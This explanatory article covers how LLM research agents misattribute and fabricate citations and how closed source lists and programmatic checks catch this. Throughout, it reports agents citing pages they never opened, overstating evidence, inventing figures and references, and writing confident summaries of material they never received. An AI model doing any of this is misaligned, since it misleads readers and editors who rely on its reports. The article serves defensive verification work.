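A search tool usually returns a short extract with each link, and an agent can cite the link without opening the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often this happens in agents' reports on 65 research questions. GPT-5.6 Luna cited 496 documents and opened 95 of them (19%). Claude Sonnet 5 cited 1,458 and opened 34 (2%). Each model wrote more than two-thirds of its reports without opening any of the pages it cited.

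Luna worked mostly from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about a paragraph. An extract can end before the text that explains a figure. If one from the Dunmere household survey stopped after "Satisfaction stood at 41%", the agent would have the number but not the group it describes, and would be guessing if it wrote "homeowners".

Singha Roy and colleagues then tested whether reading helps. They had both models rewrite their reports on 61 of the questions with the full text of the cited documents in the prompt and web search turned off. They also tried adding instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. A language model scored the main conclusions of each report from 1 to 5 for how far they went beyond the cited documents. These are the shares that scored 3 or more, which the researchers count as materially overstated:

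| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Full documents alone made a modest difference, and for Luna, so did instructions alone. Together they cut the overstated share by more than half for both models. One web-search report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without losing old ones recommended protecting old knowledge softly and never freezing it permanently, although the cited documents also supported freezing. When given the full documents and the instructions, the model listed both methods.

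This is the best evidence here that agents overstate sources partly because they haven't read them. However, the models given full documents also didn't have to search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading. A human annotator agreed that a claim was materially overstated in only 62% of the cases the judge flagged. That error matters more for the absolute figures than for the comparison, since the same judge scored every condition.

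Reading also can't be the whole explanation, since a quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions were still overstated under the best conditions. The wording of the question may contribute. Singha Roy and colleagues read examples and noticed more overstatement when the agent was asked which of two methods was more promising. That wording presupposes a winner, and the agent drops qualifications to justify its choice.

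A page may fail to load, require a login or arrive cut off. If the tool returns an error message, the model can respond to it. If the tool returns empty or shortened text without a warning, nothing in the prompt shows that text is missing, and the model can still write a typical summary from the title and its general knowledge. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), reports that when testers at OpenAI removed images, o3 still gave confident answers about them in 86.7% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 9%. These figures are second-hand and concern images and older models. They make it plausible that agents also write about pages that never loaded, but they don't show how often this happens.

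### Losing details over a long run

More reading can also cause problems. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on their research agent's tool calls and measured how many claims the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
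| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. At every call count, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic, so the agents kept finding suitable pages but reported their contents less accurately.

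The experiment shows that the limit on searching affects accuracy, but doesn't explain why. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the model has too much information to combine and begins to mix up its sources. An agent that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The paper doesn't report how many claims were checked at each depth, so it is hard to know how reliable the drop to 16.7% is.

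A result from Singha Roy and colleagues counts against a simple version of the overload theory. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within a single system, the number of documents in a report had almost no correlation with overstatement (0.03). One of the two studies checked single sentences and the other checked overall conclusions, but if volume alone caused errors, a system's reports with more documents should still have overstated more.

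Errors may depend more on whether an agent combines sources in one summary than on how many sources it uses. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent in three systems wrote with what it had received. In summaries of a single document, 0.9% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, where one summary covers all the documents that a search returned, the rate was 62.0%. The systems run on different models, so the number of documents per summary doesn't explain the whole difference.

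One experiment replaced AI-Q's notes, which merge several documents, with extracts from single pages. This is a better test because the rest of the system stayed the same. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The instruction not to use uncited information produced about the same gain, with similar uncertainty.

Once an error enters the notes, later agents may pass it on. Hirsch and colleagues traced one claim that a searching agent had invented and two later agents copied unchanged into the report. Some statistics reached the report with a citation that had never supported them. Citations also get lost, and some in MS-Agent's final reports pointed to the system's own notes instead of a source.

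In AI-Q, the tracing attributed 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the agent that wrote those reports. That figure may be too high, because the method works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent whose output doesn't match its input. If two agents made an error in the same claim, the method attributes it only to the later one.

Even a coding agent working alone passes notes to itself when it condenses its own history. Hirsch and colleagues list this among the points where details can get lost. The summary of a long run might keep "satisfaction 41%" and S3 but drop "among tenants". This is a reasonable guess from the experiments on notes, which did not test such summaries separately.

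### No error message for a false sentence

When a coding agent runs a program that calls a nonexistent function, the program stops and prints an error. The error goes into the next prompt, and the model can correct the mistake. But if the agent writes "41% of homeowners" in an article when the source says "41% of tenants", the file still saves, and the model receives the same success message it would have received for the correct wording.

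The same difference could affect training. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, grades a code change by running tests. A developer can't run an article, so a person or model has to read it and judge whether the sources support it. If training rewards articles based on that judgement, a fluent article with a plausible reference could score as well as an accurate one. This is an inference from how the tools work, not an experimental result.

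The contrast is also not absolute. A program with faulty logic can run without raising an error, and working code can still come with an inaccurate description, as it did in many of the papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

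## Building the source list and fixing it before writing

A program can raise an error for a bad citation only if it has something to compare the citation with, so the source list has to exist before the agent starts writing. If the list contains five sources, labeled S1 to S5, the program can reject a citation to S7. Without the list, it would have to check whether the source exists at all, which it can't always determine because no database covers everything that people have published.

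Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five reference checkers on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught the most bad references, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the bad references. Even a database match doesn't prove that a paper exists, since *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a nonexistent paper that has an entry in Google Scholar.

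In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested how a closed source list affects what models cite. They gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 four real papers and asked for a literature review on six topics, with at least one citation per topic. None of the papers covered the last two topics. When GPT-5.2 was allowed to cite sources outside the list, it fabricated 34 of 135 citations, mostly by attaching the wrong authors or year to a real identifier. GPT-4o mini fabricated none, but it wrote about every uncovered topic without citing a source.

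In the other condition, the instructions limited citations to the four papers and asked for a placeholder where none of them fitted. Neither model fabricated any of its 168 citations, and together they marked as gaps 88 of 90 topics that the papers didn't cover. The list may not be the only reason for this result, since the instructions also allowed the models to leave a gap.

### The record for one source

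Each source on the list has a record with eight fields. This is the record for the household survey in the Dunmere example:

| Field | Content for S3 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | S3 |
| Address | The full web address of the survey |
| Title | *Heating in Dunmere Homes: A Household Survey* |
| Authors | A. Brandreth |
| Date | 2025 |
| Stored text | The whole survey, including "Satisfaction stood at 41% among tenants and 58% among homeowners." |
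| Time of retrieval | 3 March 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Hash | The SHA-256 value of the stored text (64 characters) |

The draft cites each source by its identifier, so nobody should reuse an identifier for another source. A program should copy the title, authors and date from the page or a library database, as Jha and colleagues did for their four papers. If the model types them from memory, the source list may contain chimeric references.

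A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing the text almost always changes the code. A toy version starts at 0 and, for each character, multiplies the total by 31, adds the character's standard code number and keeps the last three digits. It turns "41%" into 528 and "58%" into 706. This version has only 1,000 possible values, so many texts would share one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77, so two texts are extremely unlikely to share a value by chance.

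Before each check, the program rehashes the stored text and compares the result with the recorded hash. If someone had changed "tenants" to "homeowners" in the copy of S3, the hashes would differ and the check would stop. This works only if the agent can't edit the recorded hash, so the list should be stored where the agent has read-only access. A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since someone saved it, and the saved copy may have been bad from the start.

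### Why the text is saved

If a checker fetches each page again instead of keeping a copy, the page may have changed or disappeared. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) used 6,156 pairs of claims and web sources, with supporting passages from 2023, and fetched the sources again in October 2026. Of these pairs, 11.0% pointed to dead pages, 36.4% to pages that refused the request or failed to load, and 12.2% to pages that loaded without usable content. The remaining 40.5% of claims could still be compared with a live page. Among those that the 2023 passage had supported, 5.8% were no longer supported by the live page.

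A check that depends on the live web can give different results for the same draft, so it isn't deterministic. This is true even though most articles take much less than three years to write, and some of the pages that Zhang's simple program couldn't fetch would have opened in a browser.

Fetching a source again suits documentation that must match the current version of a page. *Teaching AI to Verify Its Sources* (Gaigalas, 2026) describes apysource, a tool that makes a software build fail when a quoted phrase disappears from its source. For an article, the acceptance check can use the stored text while a separate program looks for changed pages.

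### Partial, blocked and missing pages

A status code of 200 normally means a request succeeded, but the page the server sends may not be the one the agent asked for. Zhang fetched 7,293 pages with a simple program, and 60.2% returned a 200. Of those, 20.9% lacked the main content. Some had menus but no article, and others were error pages, consent screens or bot checks. A program that saves whatever arrives would store such a page under the real source's identifier.

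Simple rules catch most of these cases. Zhang's best combination of rules flagged a page if it had fewer than 930 characters, if the site had redirected the request to its homepage, or if the text resembled the site's response to a made-up address. It caught 86% of unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of usable ones. Zhang had included made-up addresses in the sample, and with those excluded, it caught 79%. Most of the pages it missed had enough menu text to pass the length test.

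The record therefore needs a ninth field for the outcome of the fetch, with a rule for each outcome:

| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Full text | Add the source. |
| Part of the text, such as an abstract | Add it and mark it as partial. Only the saved part can support a claim. |
| Menus without an article | Fetch it again with a browser that runs the page's scripts. |
| Paywall, login or bot test | Ask a person with access for a copy, or leave the source out. |
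| Error page, or a different page | Look for an archived copy, or leave the source out. |

An abstract can support a claim about a study's main result, but not a claim that the study left something out. In Zhang's simulation, using a browser only for flagged pages gave about as much usable content as using it for every page, and took 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6.

Agents also often cite pages they have seen only as short extracts in search results. The safest rule is to count a source only after a program has opened and saved the page. Rao and colleagues suspect that a rule like this explains why OpenAI's research agent invented fewer web addresses than Google's, but they could not verify it. If the list does include extracts, the program should store only the extract, so that the checker doesn't treat the whole page as text the agent has seen.

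### Who may add a source

Systems differ in how much they leave to the agent. With apysource, the agent registers its own sources, and the tool confirms only that the quoted words are on the page. In *Paper Pilot*, a human owner approves the literature before drafting begins. As a reasonable compromise, the agent can propose a URL, a separate program can fetch the page and fill in the record, and a person can approve the entry. The agent should never supply the stored text, because it could then make up evidence for its own claims.

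The same steps work when the agent finds a gap while writing. For the claim that heat pumps cut heating bills by a third, the agent would leave a placeholder and request a source on bills. If the person approves a source, it gets the next unused identifier. The list gets a new version number and a new hash, but the existing records don't change. If nobody finds a suitable source, the agent removes the claim from the draft.

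Permissions enforce these rules better than instructions do. After the first draft, Jha and colleagues told their models that the editor would not accept placeholders. GPT-4o mini then cited a fabricated source or one outside the list for 26 of the 36 topics the list didn't cover. GPT-5.2 did so for only 2 of 24, and it asked for suitable papers. The papers also included a false note lifting the restriction, which both models ignored. These models are old, and newer ones may resist pressure better, but an agent without write access to the list can't add to it even if a user insists.

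The source list must exclude the agent's own notes, summaries and earlier drafts. Suppose the agent guesses that heat pumps warm 23% of Dunmere's homes, saves the guess in its notes and later cites the notes. The claim then passes every string comparison because it matches its source exactly. A program can prevent this by accepting only text that it fetched itself from outside the agent's working folder. It should also exclude any website where the agent publishes.

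Results the agent computed need separate treatment because no outside page contains them. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a system that links each reported number to the line of code that produced it, and each background fact to an outside source. The evidence for a computed number is the output the code saved when it ran, not the agent's description of that output.

### Marking the draft for a program

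A program also has to match each citation to its claim. The simplest format puts one identifier directly after each claim, for example "Contractors fitted 312 heat pumps in 2024 {S1}." The identifier shows where a claim ends but not where it begins, so the writer puts claims from different sources in separate sentences. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead instructs the agent to wrap the exact words of each claim in a tag that contains the identifiers. This is more precise but makes the draft harder to read.

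An identifier alone leaves the checker with a whole document to search. A separate claim file solves this by pairing each claim with a passage from the stored text:

| Claim in the draft | Source | Passage from the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| 41% of homeowners were satisfied. | S3 | "Satisfaction stood at 41% among tenants and 58% among homeowners." |
| The grant paid half of every household's costs. | S4 | "The grant pays up to half of a household's installation costs." |
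| Contractors fitted 312 heat pumps in 2024. | S1 | "Contractors fitted 312 heat pumps in Dunmere during 2024." |
| The town's electricity stayed on all through January. | S5 | "Dunmere had no power cuts in January." |

The first two claims are wrong, but their rows are valid because the file only puts each claim next to its evidence. A later check has to compare their meanings. The heating-bill claim can't have a row because S7 has no stored text.

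Three string comparisons check the file. Every claim in it must appear word for word in the draft, every marked sentence in the draft must have a row, and every passage must appear in the stored text of its source. The first comparison catches a sentence that someone edited after writing its row. The third catches invented passages, such as the excerpts the AI supplied in *Claim Validation Experiment*.

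Other systems add useful columns. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives each claim a type of evidence, which determines the check that runs, and a pointer to the exact place in the source. If the program can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim without further checks. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) also records how the evidence relates to the claim, and returns unsupported, contradicted and mixed cases to the author.

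Collecting the passages before writing may improve the article too. Singha Roy and colleagues had two models revise their research reports using either the full cited documents or evidence extracted from them. The extracts were a tenth to a fifth as long but raised the reports' scores on an expert-written marking scheme at least as much. The scheme measured overall quality, so the result doesn't show that the citations became more accurate.

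### Limiting identifiers during generation

A program can also prevent the model from writing an unlisted identifier. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a search system that generates the identifiers of scientific papers. At each step, the system gives zero probability to any token that can't continue a valid identifier.

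Suppose the Dunmere writer has produced the "S" of an identifier for the heating-bill claim, and gives "7" a probability of 0.6, "4" 0.3 and "1" 0.1. The list only has S1 to S5, so the program removes "7". The other two probabilities rise proportionally to 0.75 and 0.25, so the model will probably cite S4, the guide to the grant, which doesn't support the claim. This error is harder to catch than an invented source. The writer needs a way to mark "no source", though it may still not use it.

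Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared three ways of making small open-weight models cite a document and copy a passage from it. The first relied on instructions. The second blocked any token that would break the format or depart from the document's text. The third let the model write freely, then replaced inexact passages with the closest match in the document it had named. These scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well the cited passages matched the right ones on three sets of questions:

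| Questions and model | Instructions | Blocked tokens | Matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA, Gemma 3 12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ, Gemma 3 12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma 3 12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Blocking tokens usually worked better than giving the model instructions, but matching its output to the sources afterwards did at least as well in every comparison. Even with blocking, a model can copy a real passage exactly but choose the wrong one. On BioASQ, where each question came with five documents, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two. Larger models may choose passages better.

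Checking after writing seems the better default for articles. It works with hosted models whose token probabilities the user can't change, and it leaves S7 visible, so the editor can see that the claim beside it may have no source.

### PaperClaw

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperClaw, a system of agents that does much of this. PaperClaw takes a research project from the choice of a field to a finished paper. Its designers wanted the program around the model to enforce the citation rules, because a model may ignore an instruction not to fabricate.

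For each research idea, a program without a language model builds a bibliography from open scholarly databases. A validator then checks every entry by identifier in one database and by title in another, and labels it VERIFIED, MISMATCH, NOT FOUND or UNKNOWN. Keeping NOT FOUND separate from UNKNOWN makes sense, because finding no match is different from getting an inconclusive result. The model that writes the paper receives only the validated entries. The agent can add a source as it works, but only through a tool that first matches it to a real publication.

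After the agent writes the paper, a reviewer that also contains no language model compiles it. The reviewer checks for citations with no bibliography entry (such as an S7 in the text), missing figures, missing sections and pages over the limit. The agent fixes the reported problems, and the two steps repeat until the reviewer finds none.

PaperClaw validates references, but neither its validator nor its reviewer compares a sentence with the text of the paper it cites, so an unsupported figure such as "41% of homeowners" would pass. The agent can also add any real paper, even an irrelevant one.

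The published tests also don't show how well the citation checks work. Ye and colleagues had Claude grade whole papers, and PaperClaw's scored 7.0 out of 10 overall, compared with 4.8 for the next best system. They write that they used the same procedure for their own bibliography and that every reference in it resolves to a real work. But the caption of their first table has "(?)" where the citation for one rival system should be. Typesetting software usually prints that when a citation matches no entry. The reviewer is supposed to catch this, so either it missed the error or nobody ran it on the final version.

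### What a list cannot guarantee

The draft may cite any approved source, but an approved source can still be wrong. If the council miscounted its heat pumps, the claim that contractors fitted 312 will pass every comparison with S1.

The list may also be too short for the article. None of the five Dunmere sources gives heating bills from before and after installation, so they cannot support a claim about savings. A closed list makes such gaps visible, but a writer who must reach a set length may fill them by claiming more than the sources support.

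Fair selection is harder to check because a program has access only to the sources that someone chose. Three of the Dunmere sources are the council, an engineer who worked on the project and the office behind the grant, so an article could cite them accurately and still be one-sided. Amani and colleagues found that the websites chatbots cite tend to be more popular than their search results overall. Zhao and colleagues found signs that even the real references in papers with invented ones are skewed towards prominent authors.

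Dropping every source the agent can't open can bias the source list against scholarly work and toward whatever is free to read. Among the cited sources in Zhang's study, four document and academic hosts accounted for 67% of the block pages and bot tests that arrived with a success code. If the agent logs each rejected source and the reason, an editor can see what is missing and ask for copies before the agent starts to write.

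## Checking that every citation matches a listed source

With a fixed source list, a program can find the citation to S7 (a), the wrong author and title beside S3 (b), and the 23% with no citation (f). It first has to extract the citations from the draft, and any extraction error carries over into every later check.

### Extracting the citations

Onweller and colleagues wrote their parser for reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, links and lists with symbols. The first six steps below follow their parser, and the seventh adds a comparison of the citations with the source list.

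1. Standardise the line endings and spaces.
2. Remove blocks of code. Many programming languages put a number in square brackets to pick an item from a list, which looks just like a numbered citation.
3. Build a syntax tree, in which each heading, paragraph and link is a separate node.
4. Go through the tree and collect every numbered marker, footnote, link and bare address. Expand ranges, so that S1–S3 counts as S1, S2 and S3.
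5. Standardise the web addresses and merge duplicates.
6. Split the text into sentences and assign citations to each one.
7. Report every cited identifier that is not on the source list.

In the Dunmere draft, step 7 reports only S7. A plain search for "S7" would also have found it here, but would miss it in a range such as S5–S8.

Step 5 is needed because two different addresses can lead to the same page. One may have capital letters in the domain name, a tracking code from a newsletter, or an ending that only jumps to a section of the page. The program can safely remove those differences. It shouldn't change the rest of the address to lower case or delete everything after a question mark, because on many sites those characters determine which page opens, and an unlisted page could then pass as a listed one.

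The parser checks only citations written as identifiers. If the agent writes "(Moxon, 2025)" instead, step 4 misses it, so step 7 can't reject it. The program should therefore also search for years in brackets and phrases such as "et al.", and report any without an identifier next to them.

### Assigning sentences to citations

The parser lets a citation cover the uncited sentences before it because models often use one reference for several related claims. It therefore attributes the uncited 23% figure in the Dunmere draft to S1, and an editor might look for a misreading of S1 even though the agent never had a source for the figure. If the same sentence came at the end of the article, the parser would correctly leave it uncited because no citation would follow it.

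The rule can also make a correct claim fail. Suppose a paragraph introduces the household survey and cites S3, then gives the tenants' satisfaction without a citation, and ends by citing S1 for the 312 heat pumps. The information in the middle sentence comes from S3, but the parser assigns it to S1.

An accurate sentence with two citations could fail twice, because the parser treats the sentence as one claim and pairs all of it with each source separately. For example, "Contractors fitted 312 heat pumps {S1} and 58% of homeowners were satisfied {S3}" is accurate, but neither source supports the whole sentence.

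All three problems disappear if each sentence makes one claim and has its own identifier. If an article must let several sentences share a citation, the program should at least look for uncited sentences before it applies any citation to earlier sentences, and it should not carry a citation back past the start of the paragraph.

### Comparing the printed details with the record

The survey claim (b) passes the membership test because S3 is on the list, so the program also has to compare the printed details. Titles need some tolerance for misprints, which a similarity score can provide. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, use this one:

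similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

The number of "edits" is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. The program first changes both titles to lower case and removes punctuation. This leaves 27 characters in the draft's "Dunmere Home Heating Report" and 43 in the recorded "Heating in Dunmere Homes: A Household Survey". Turning one into the other takes 28 edits, so the similarity is 100 × (1 − 28/43), or about 35. If the draft's only error were "Home" for "Homes", the distance would be one edit and the score about 98, so a threshold of 90 separates the two cases.

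That threshold would reject some correct references too. "Heating in Dunmere Homes", without the subtitle, scores only 56. *CiteAnchor* (2026) handles such cases by also checking whether one title largely contains the other. With a closed list, adding the short title to the record is simpler.

The other fields need simpler comparisons. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, give each field one of three results: match, mismatch, or missing if either side has no value. For claim (b), the comparison looks like this:

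| Field | Draft | Record for S3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | S3 | S3 | Match |
| Title | *Dunmere Home Heating Report* | *Heating in Dunmere Homes: A Household Survey* | Mismatch (35) |
| First author | Moxon | Brandreth | Mismatch |
| Year | None | 2025 | Missing |

The program can also search the other records for "Moxon" and report that the name belongs to S5, so the editor can see that the agent mixed up two sources.

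Some tools combine the fields into one score, which can hide an error in one of them. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that gives the title a weight of 60%, the authors 25% and the journal 15%, and labels a reference "verified" if it scores at least 80. A reference with the right title and journal but only one correct author out of five scores 60 + 5 + 15 = 80 and passes. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a tool that uses a weighted score more safely, to choose the most likely database record before comparing the fields separately.

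It is better still for the agent to write only "S3" and for a program to print the author, title and year from the record. This would have prevented the wrong reference in (b), though the agent could still write "Moxon's survey" in the text.

### Flagging sentences without a citation

A simple rule for uncited claims flags any sentence that has no identifier but contains a digit or a name. The program can treat a capitalised word as a name unless it is the first word of the sentence. It should ignore "Dunmere", which would otherwise flag much of the article. These are its results for the 23% claim and four invented sentences:

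| Sentence without a citation | Flagged | Needs a source |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps now warm 23% of the town's homes. | Yes | Yes |
| The scheme's designer was Joan Petrie. | Yes | Yes |
| Most households save money with a heat pump. | No | Yes |
| Brandreth surveyed the town twice. | No | Yes |
| The next 2 sections cover costs. | Yes | No |

Checking for number words and for names that appear in the sources would catch the fourth sentence, as well as claims such as "a quarter of homes". It would miss the third sentence, which makes a general claim in ordinary words. Claims about causes and comparisons are often worded this way, and they can matter more to an article's argument than its figures do.

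A stricter rule requires every sentence to have either a source identifier or a mark showing that it needs no source, and the program flags any sentence with neither. This check doesn't depend on how a sentence is worded. The agent could misuse the mark, so a person should review a list of all the marked sentences, which is quick to read for a short article.

### Looking up references without a list

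When there is no source list, for instance when an editor receives a finished article, the program has to search bibliographic databases for each reference. The citation check in *MagTrace* (2026) tests separately whether a reference's identifier works and whether the paper exists, so a mistyped identifier doesn't make a real paper count as invented. It searches by DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and by title. It looks for titles first in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and then in the OpenAlex index, because Crossref covers older work poorly. It saves every result, so anyone can repeat the scoring offline and get the same verdicts.

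Even so, the researchers left out 41 of the 589 citations in that experiment because each gave only a title whose closest match was too similar to reject and too different to accept. *RefVerifier* (2026) labels references such as unpublished manuscripts "unvalidatable" and uses "suspicious" only for contradictions, such as one between the title and the authors. Many of the sources in an ordinary article would need the "unvalidatable" label, because a scholarly database is unlikely to list the council's report on heat pumps or the newspaper interview with Petrie.

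A difference in one field isn't always an error either. A paper may appear first as a preprint and a year later in a journal, so *CiteAnchor* doesn't report an error if only the venue, year or identifier differs. The tool in *HALLMARK* included the abbreviations of 17 major AI conferences and journals, but abbreviated names of other journals caused many false alarms. A closed list avoids most of these problems because it specifies one version of each source.

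### Why one matching field is not enough

The 100 fabricated references in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* come from 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. The study's author sorted the references by their main fault:

| Main fault | References |
|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 |
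| Valid identifier of a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholder, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Plausible title that does not exist | 1 |

Every reference also had a second fault, which in 29 cases was a valid identifier belonging to another paper. A check that only tests whether the identifier works would have passed 33 of the 100. Checking only for familiar author names would have missed others. One reference has the correct author names for a 2020 paper on power systems but the wrong title, volume and page numbers.

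Neralla and colleagues ran their tool on the same 100 references. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Checking only titles would have been unreliable, because the titles of the 28 partial cases had an average similarity of 93.6 out of 100 to a real paper's title. Their author lists averaged only 8.1. The author lists of the six verified references averaged 60.4, so these fabrications resembled a real paper in both title and authors.

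The tool caught 94 of the 100 fabricated references, but this is probably an easy test for a database lookup. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had found these references with a similar search, so the sample leaves out any fabricated reference that its search wrongly matched to a real paper. The sample also contains no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure how often the tool raises false alarms.

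Fabricated references usually have several wrong fields, so a program that checks every field is more likely to catch them. Li and colleagues ran their tool on references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated, and the ones it correctly identified had an average of 2.24 different kinds of error each.

### Testing web addresses

For web pages outside scholarly databases, the program can start by checking the URL. Rao and colleagues published urlhealth, an 83-line tool for this. It searches the Wayback Machine only if the server reports that the page doesn't exist.

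| Server's response | Archived copy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (success) | Not checked | Live |
| 404 (not found) | Yes | Dead, but once real |
| 404 (not found) | No | Likely invented |
| Any other code, or no connection | Not checked | Unknown |

Many pages with the verdict "unknown" are real. In a set of 29,384 addresses from chatbot answers, 20.1% received this verdict, most often because the server refused access with a 403 code. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unknown pages in an automated browser. About 32% loaded normally, 57% belonged to working sites that blocked the browser, and 11% were dead. Of the pages that had returned a 403, 99.7% were not dead. By contrast, nearly half of the pages where the connection had failed were dead.

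Onweller and colleagues count blocked pages and timeouts as broken links. That makes sense for checking whether a reader can open the page, but not for checking whether the agent invented the source. The 403 responses in Rao and colleagues' data came mainly from academic publishers, so treating them as failures would penalise journal articles more than blog posts.

A "live" verdict proves little by itself, because an agent can attach a working address to the wrong title. The program should fetch the page and compare its title with the title in the draft, using the same similarity score as before.

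### What rules decide and what models decide

Three tools from 2026 check references in stages, but they give different amounts of the work to a language model. CiteTracer, by Li and colleagues, relies most on rules. It standardises capital letters, punctuation and known abbreviations, then accepts a reference without using a model if every field matches a database record. CiteCheck, by Khajavi and colleagues, uses a program to find the closest real paper and a model to compare that paper with the reference. Ali and Elawady's procedure checks whether the source exists, then whether the reference's details match it, and finally whether it supports the claim. The first two stages could run as ordinary code, but Ali and Elawady ran them as chatbot prompts in their pilot.

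| Task | CiteTracer | CiteCheck | Ali and Elawady's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the real work | Program queries databases; an agent searches the web if needed | Program queries databases; a model searches the web if needed | Model |
| Compare the fields | Rules, then a model for unclear cases | Model gives a score from 0 to 10 | Model |
| Give the verdict | Rules for clear cases, a model for the rest | Fixed thresholds on the model's score | Model |

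Of 2,450 test references, CiteTracer settled 3.6% from saved records or because they were clearly not academic works. Its matching rules settled another 61.7%, and the remaining 34.7% went to models. In the published method, the rules can only accept references. But CiteTracer accepted only 967 references (39%) in total, fewer than its rules settled, so the rules probably also reject some references or mark them as uncertain.

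CiteTracer correctly labelled 97.6% of the test references as "real", "potential" or "hallucinated". Of the 1,023 real references, it labelled 34 as hallucinated and 24 as potential. The "potential" label is for cases such as "Mike" for "Michael", or a volume number that no database lists. The models matter most in these cases. When the researchers replaced CiteTracer's three specialised model judges with one general judge, its score for them, which combines precision and recall, fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

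CiteCheck labels a reference fabricated if the model's score is below 1.25, and exact if it is 7.25 or higher. A reference with a score in between is labeled a real paper with wrong details. Khajavi and colleagues chose these thresholds using 190 references and then tested them on 792 others, all from physics. CiteCheck labeled 88.9% correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best model used alone with web search and examples. It identified fabricated references almost perfectly but was less accurate at telling small errors from acceptable variations. Because the thresholds are fixed, the same score always gets the same label, but the model can score the same reference differently on another run.

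CiteCheck also has a second model review any reference whose identifier or web search led to a real paper with a very different title. Without this review, accuracy fell to 84.9%. The survey reference in the Dunmere draft has the same kind of mismatch, a valid identifier with the wrong title.

In a pilot, Ali and Elawady tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 on 100 references. They had invented 10 of these and altered the details of 10 more. Claude caught all 10 invented references. Gemini caught all but one, whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. A character-by-character comparison might have caught it. Both models found only some of the altered references, and Ali and Elawady don't report how many of the 80 genuine ones the models wrongly flagged.

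An article with a closed source list needs much less of this machinery. Models help mainly when a database record is incomplete or when it's unclear which work is being cited. In a closed list, each identifier points to one complete record, so fixed rules can do the whole comparison.

### Real sources from the wrong field

A reference can pass all these tests and still be a poor choice. In *BizSage*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a research system for business and economics that retrieves its sources from a prepared collection of more than 130,000 papers. They searched Crossref for every citation in 20 literature surveys by each of several systems, and people reviewed the citations that didn't match.

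| System | Citations | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| BizSage | 894 | 0 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 98 | 5 |
| EvoScientist | 75 | 2 |

BizSage's result suggests that even a very large closed collection can prevent invented references, although the study did not test the collection's effect separately. About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid citations came from unrelated fields. These were real papers, so they would have passed a check of identifiers, titles and authors.

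A closed list limits this problem if someone has approved each source for the article, but the agent can still cite the wrong source on the list, such as S4 for the heating-bill claim. BizSage has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the reliability of citations in its surveys from 1 to 5. The average was 4.14 when BizSage ran on GPT-5.5 and 2.96 on Gemini 3 Flash.

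## Checking quotations word for word

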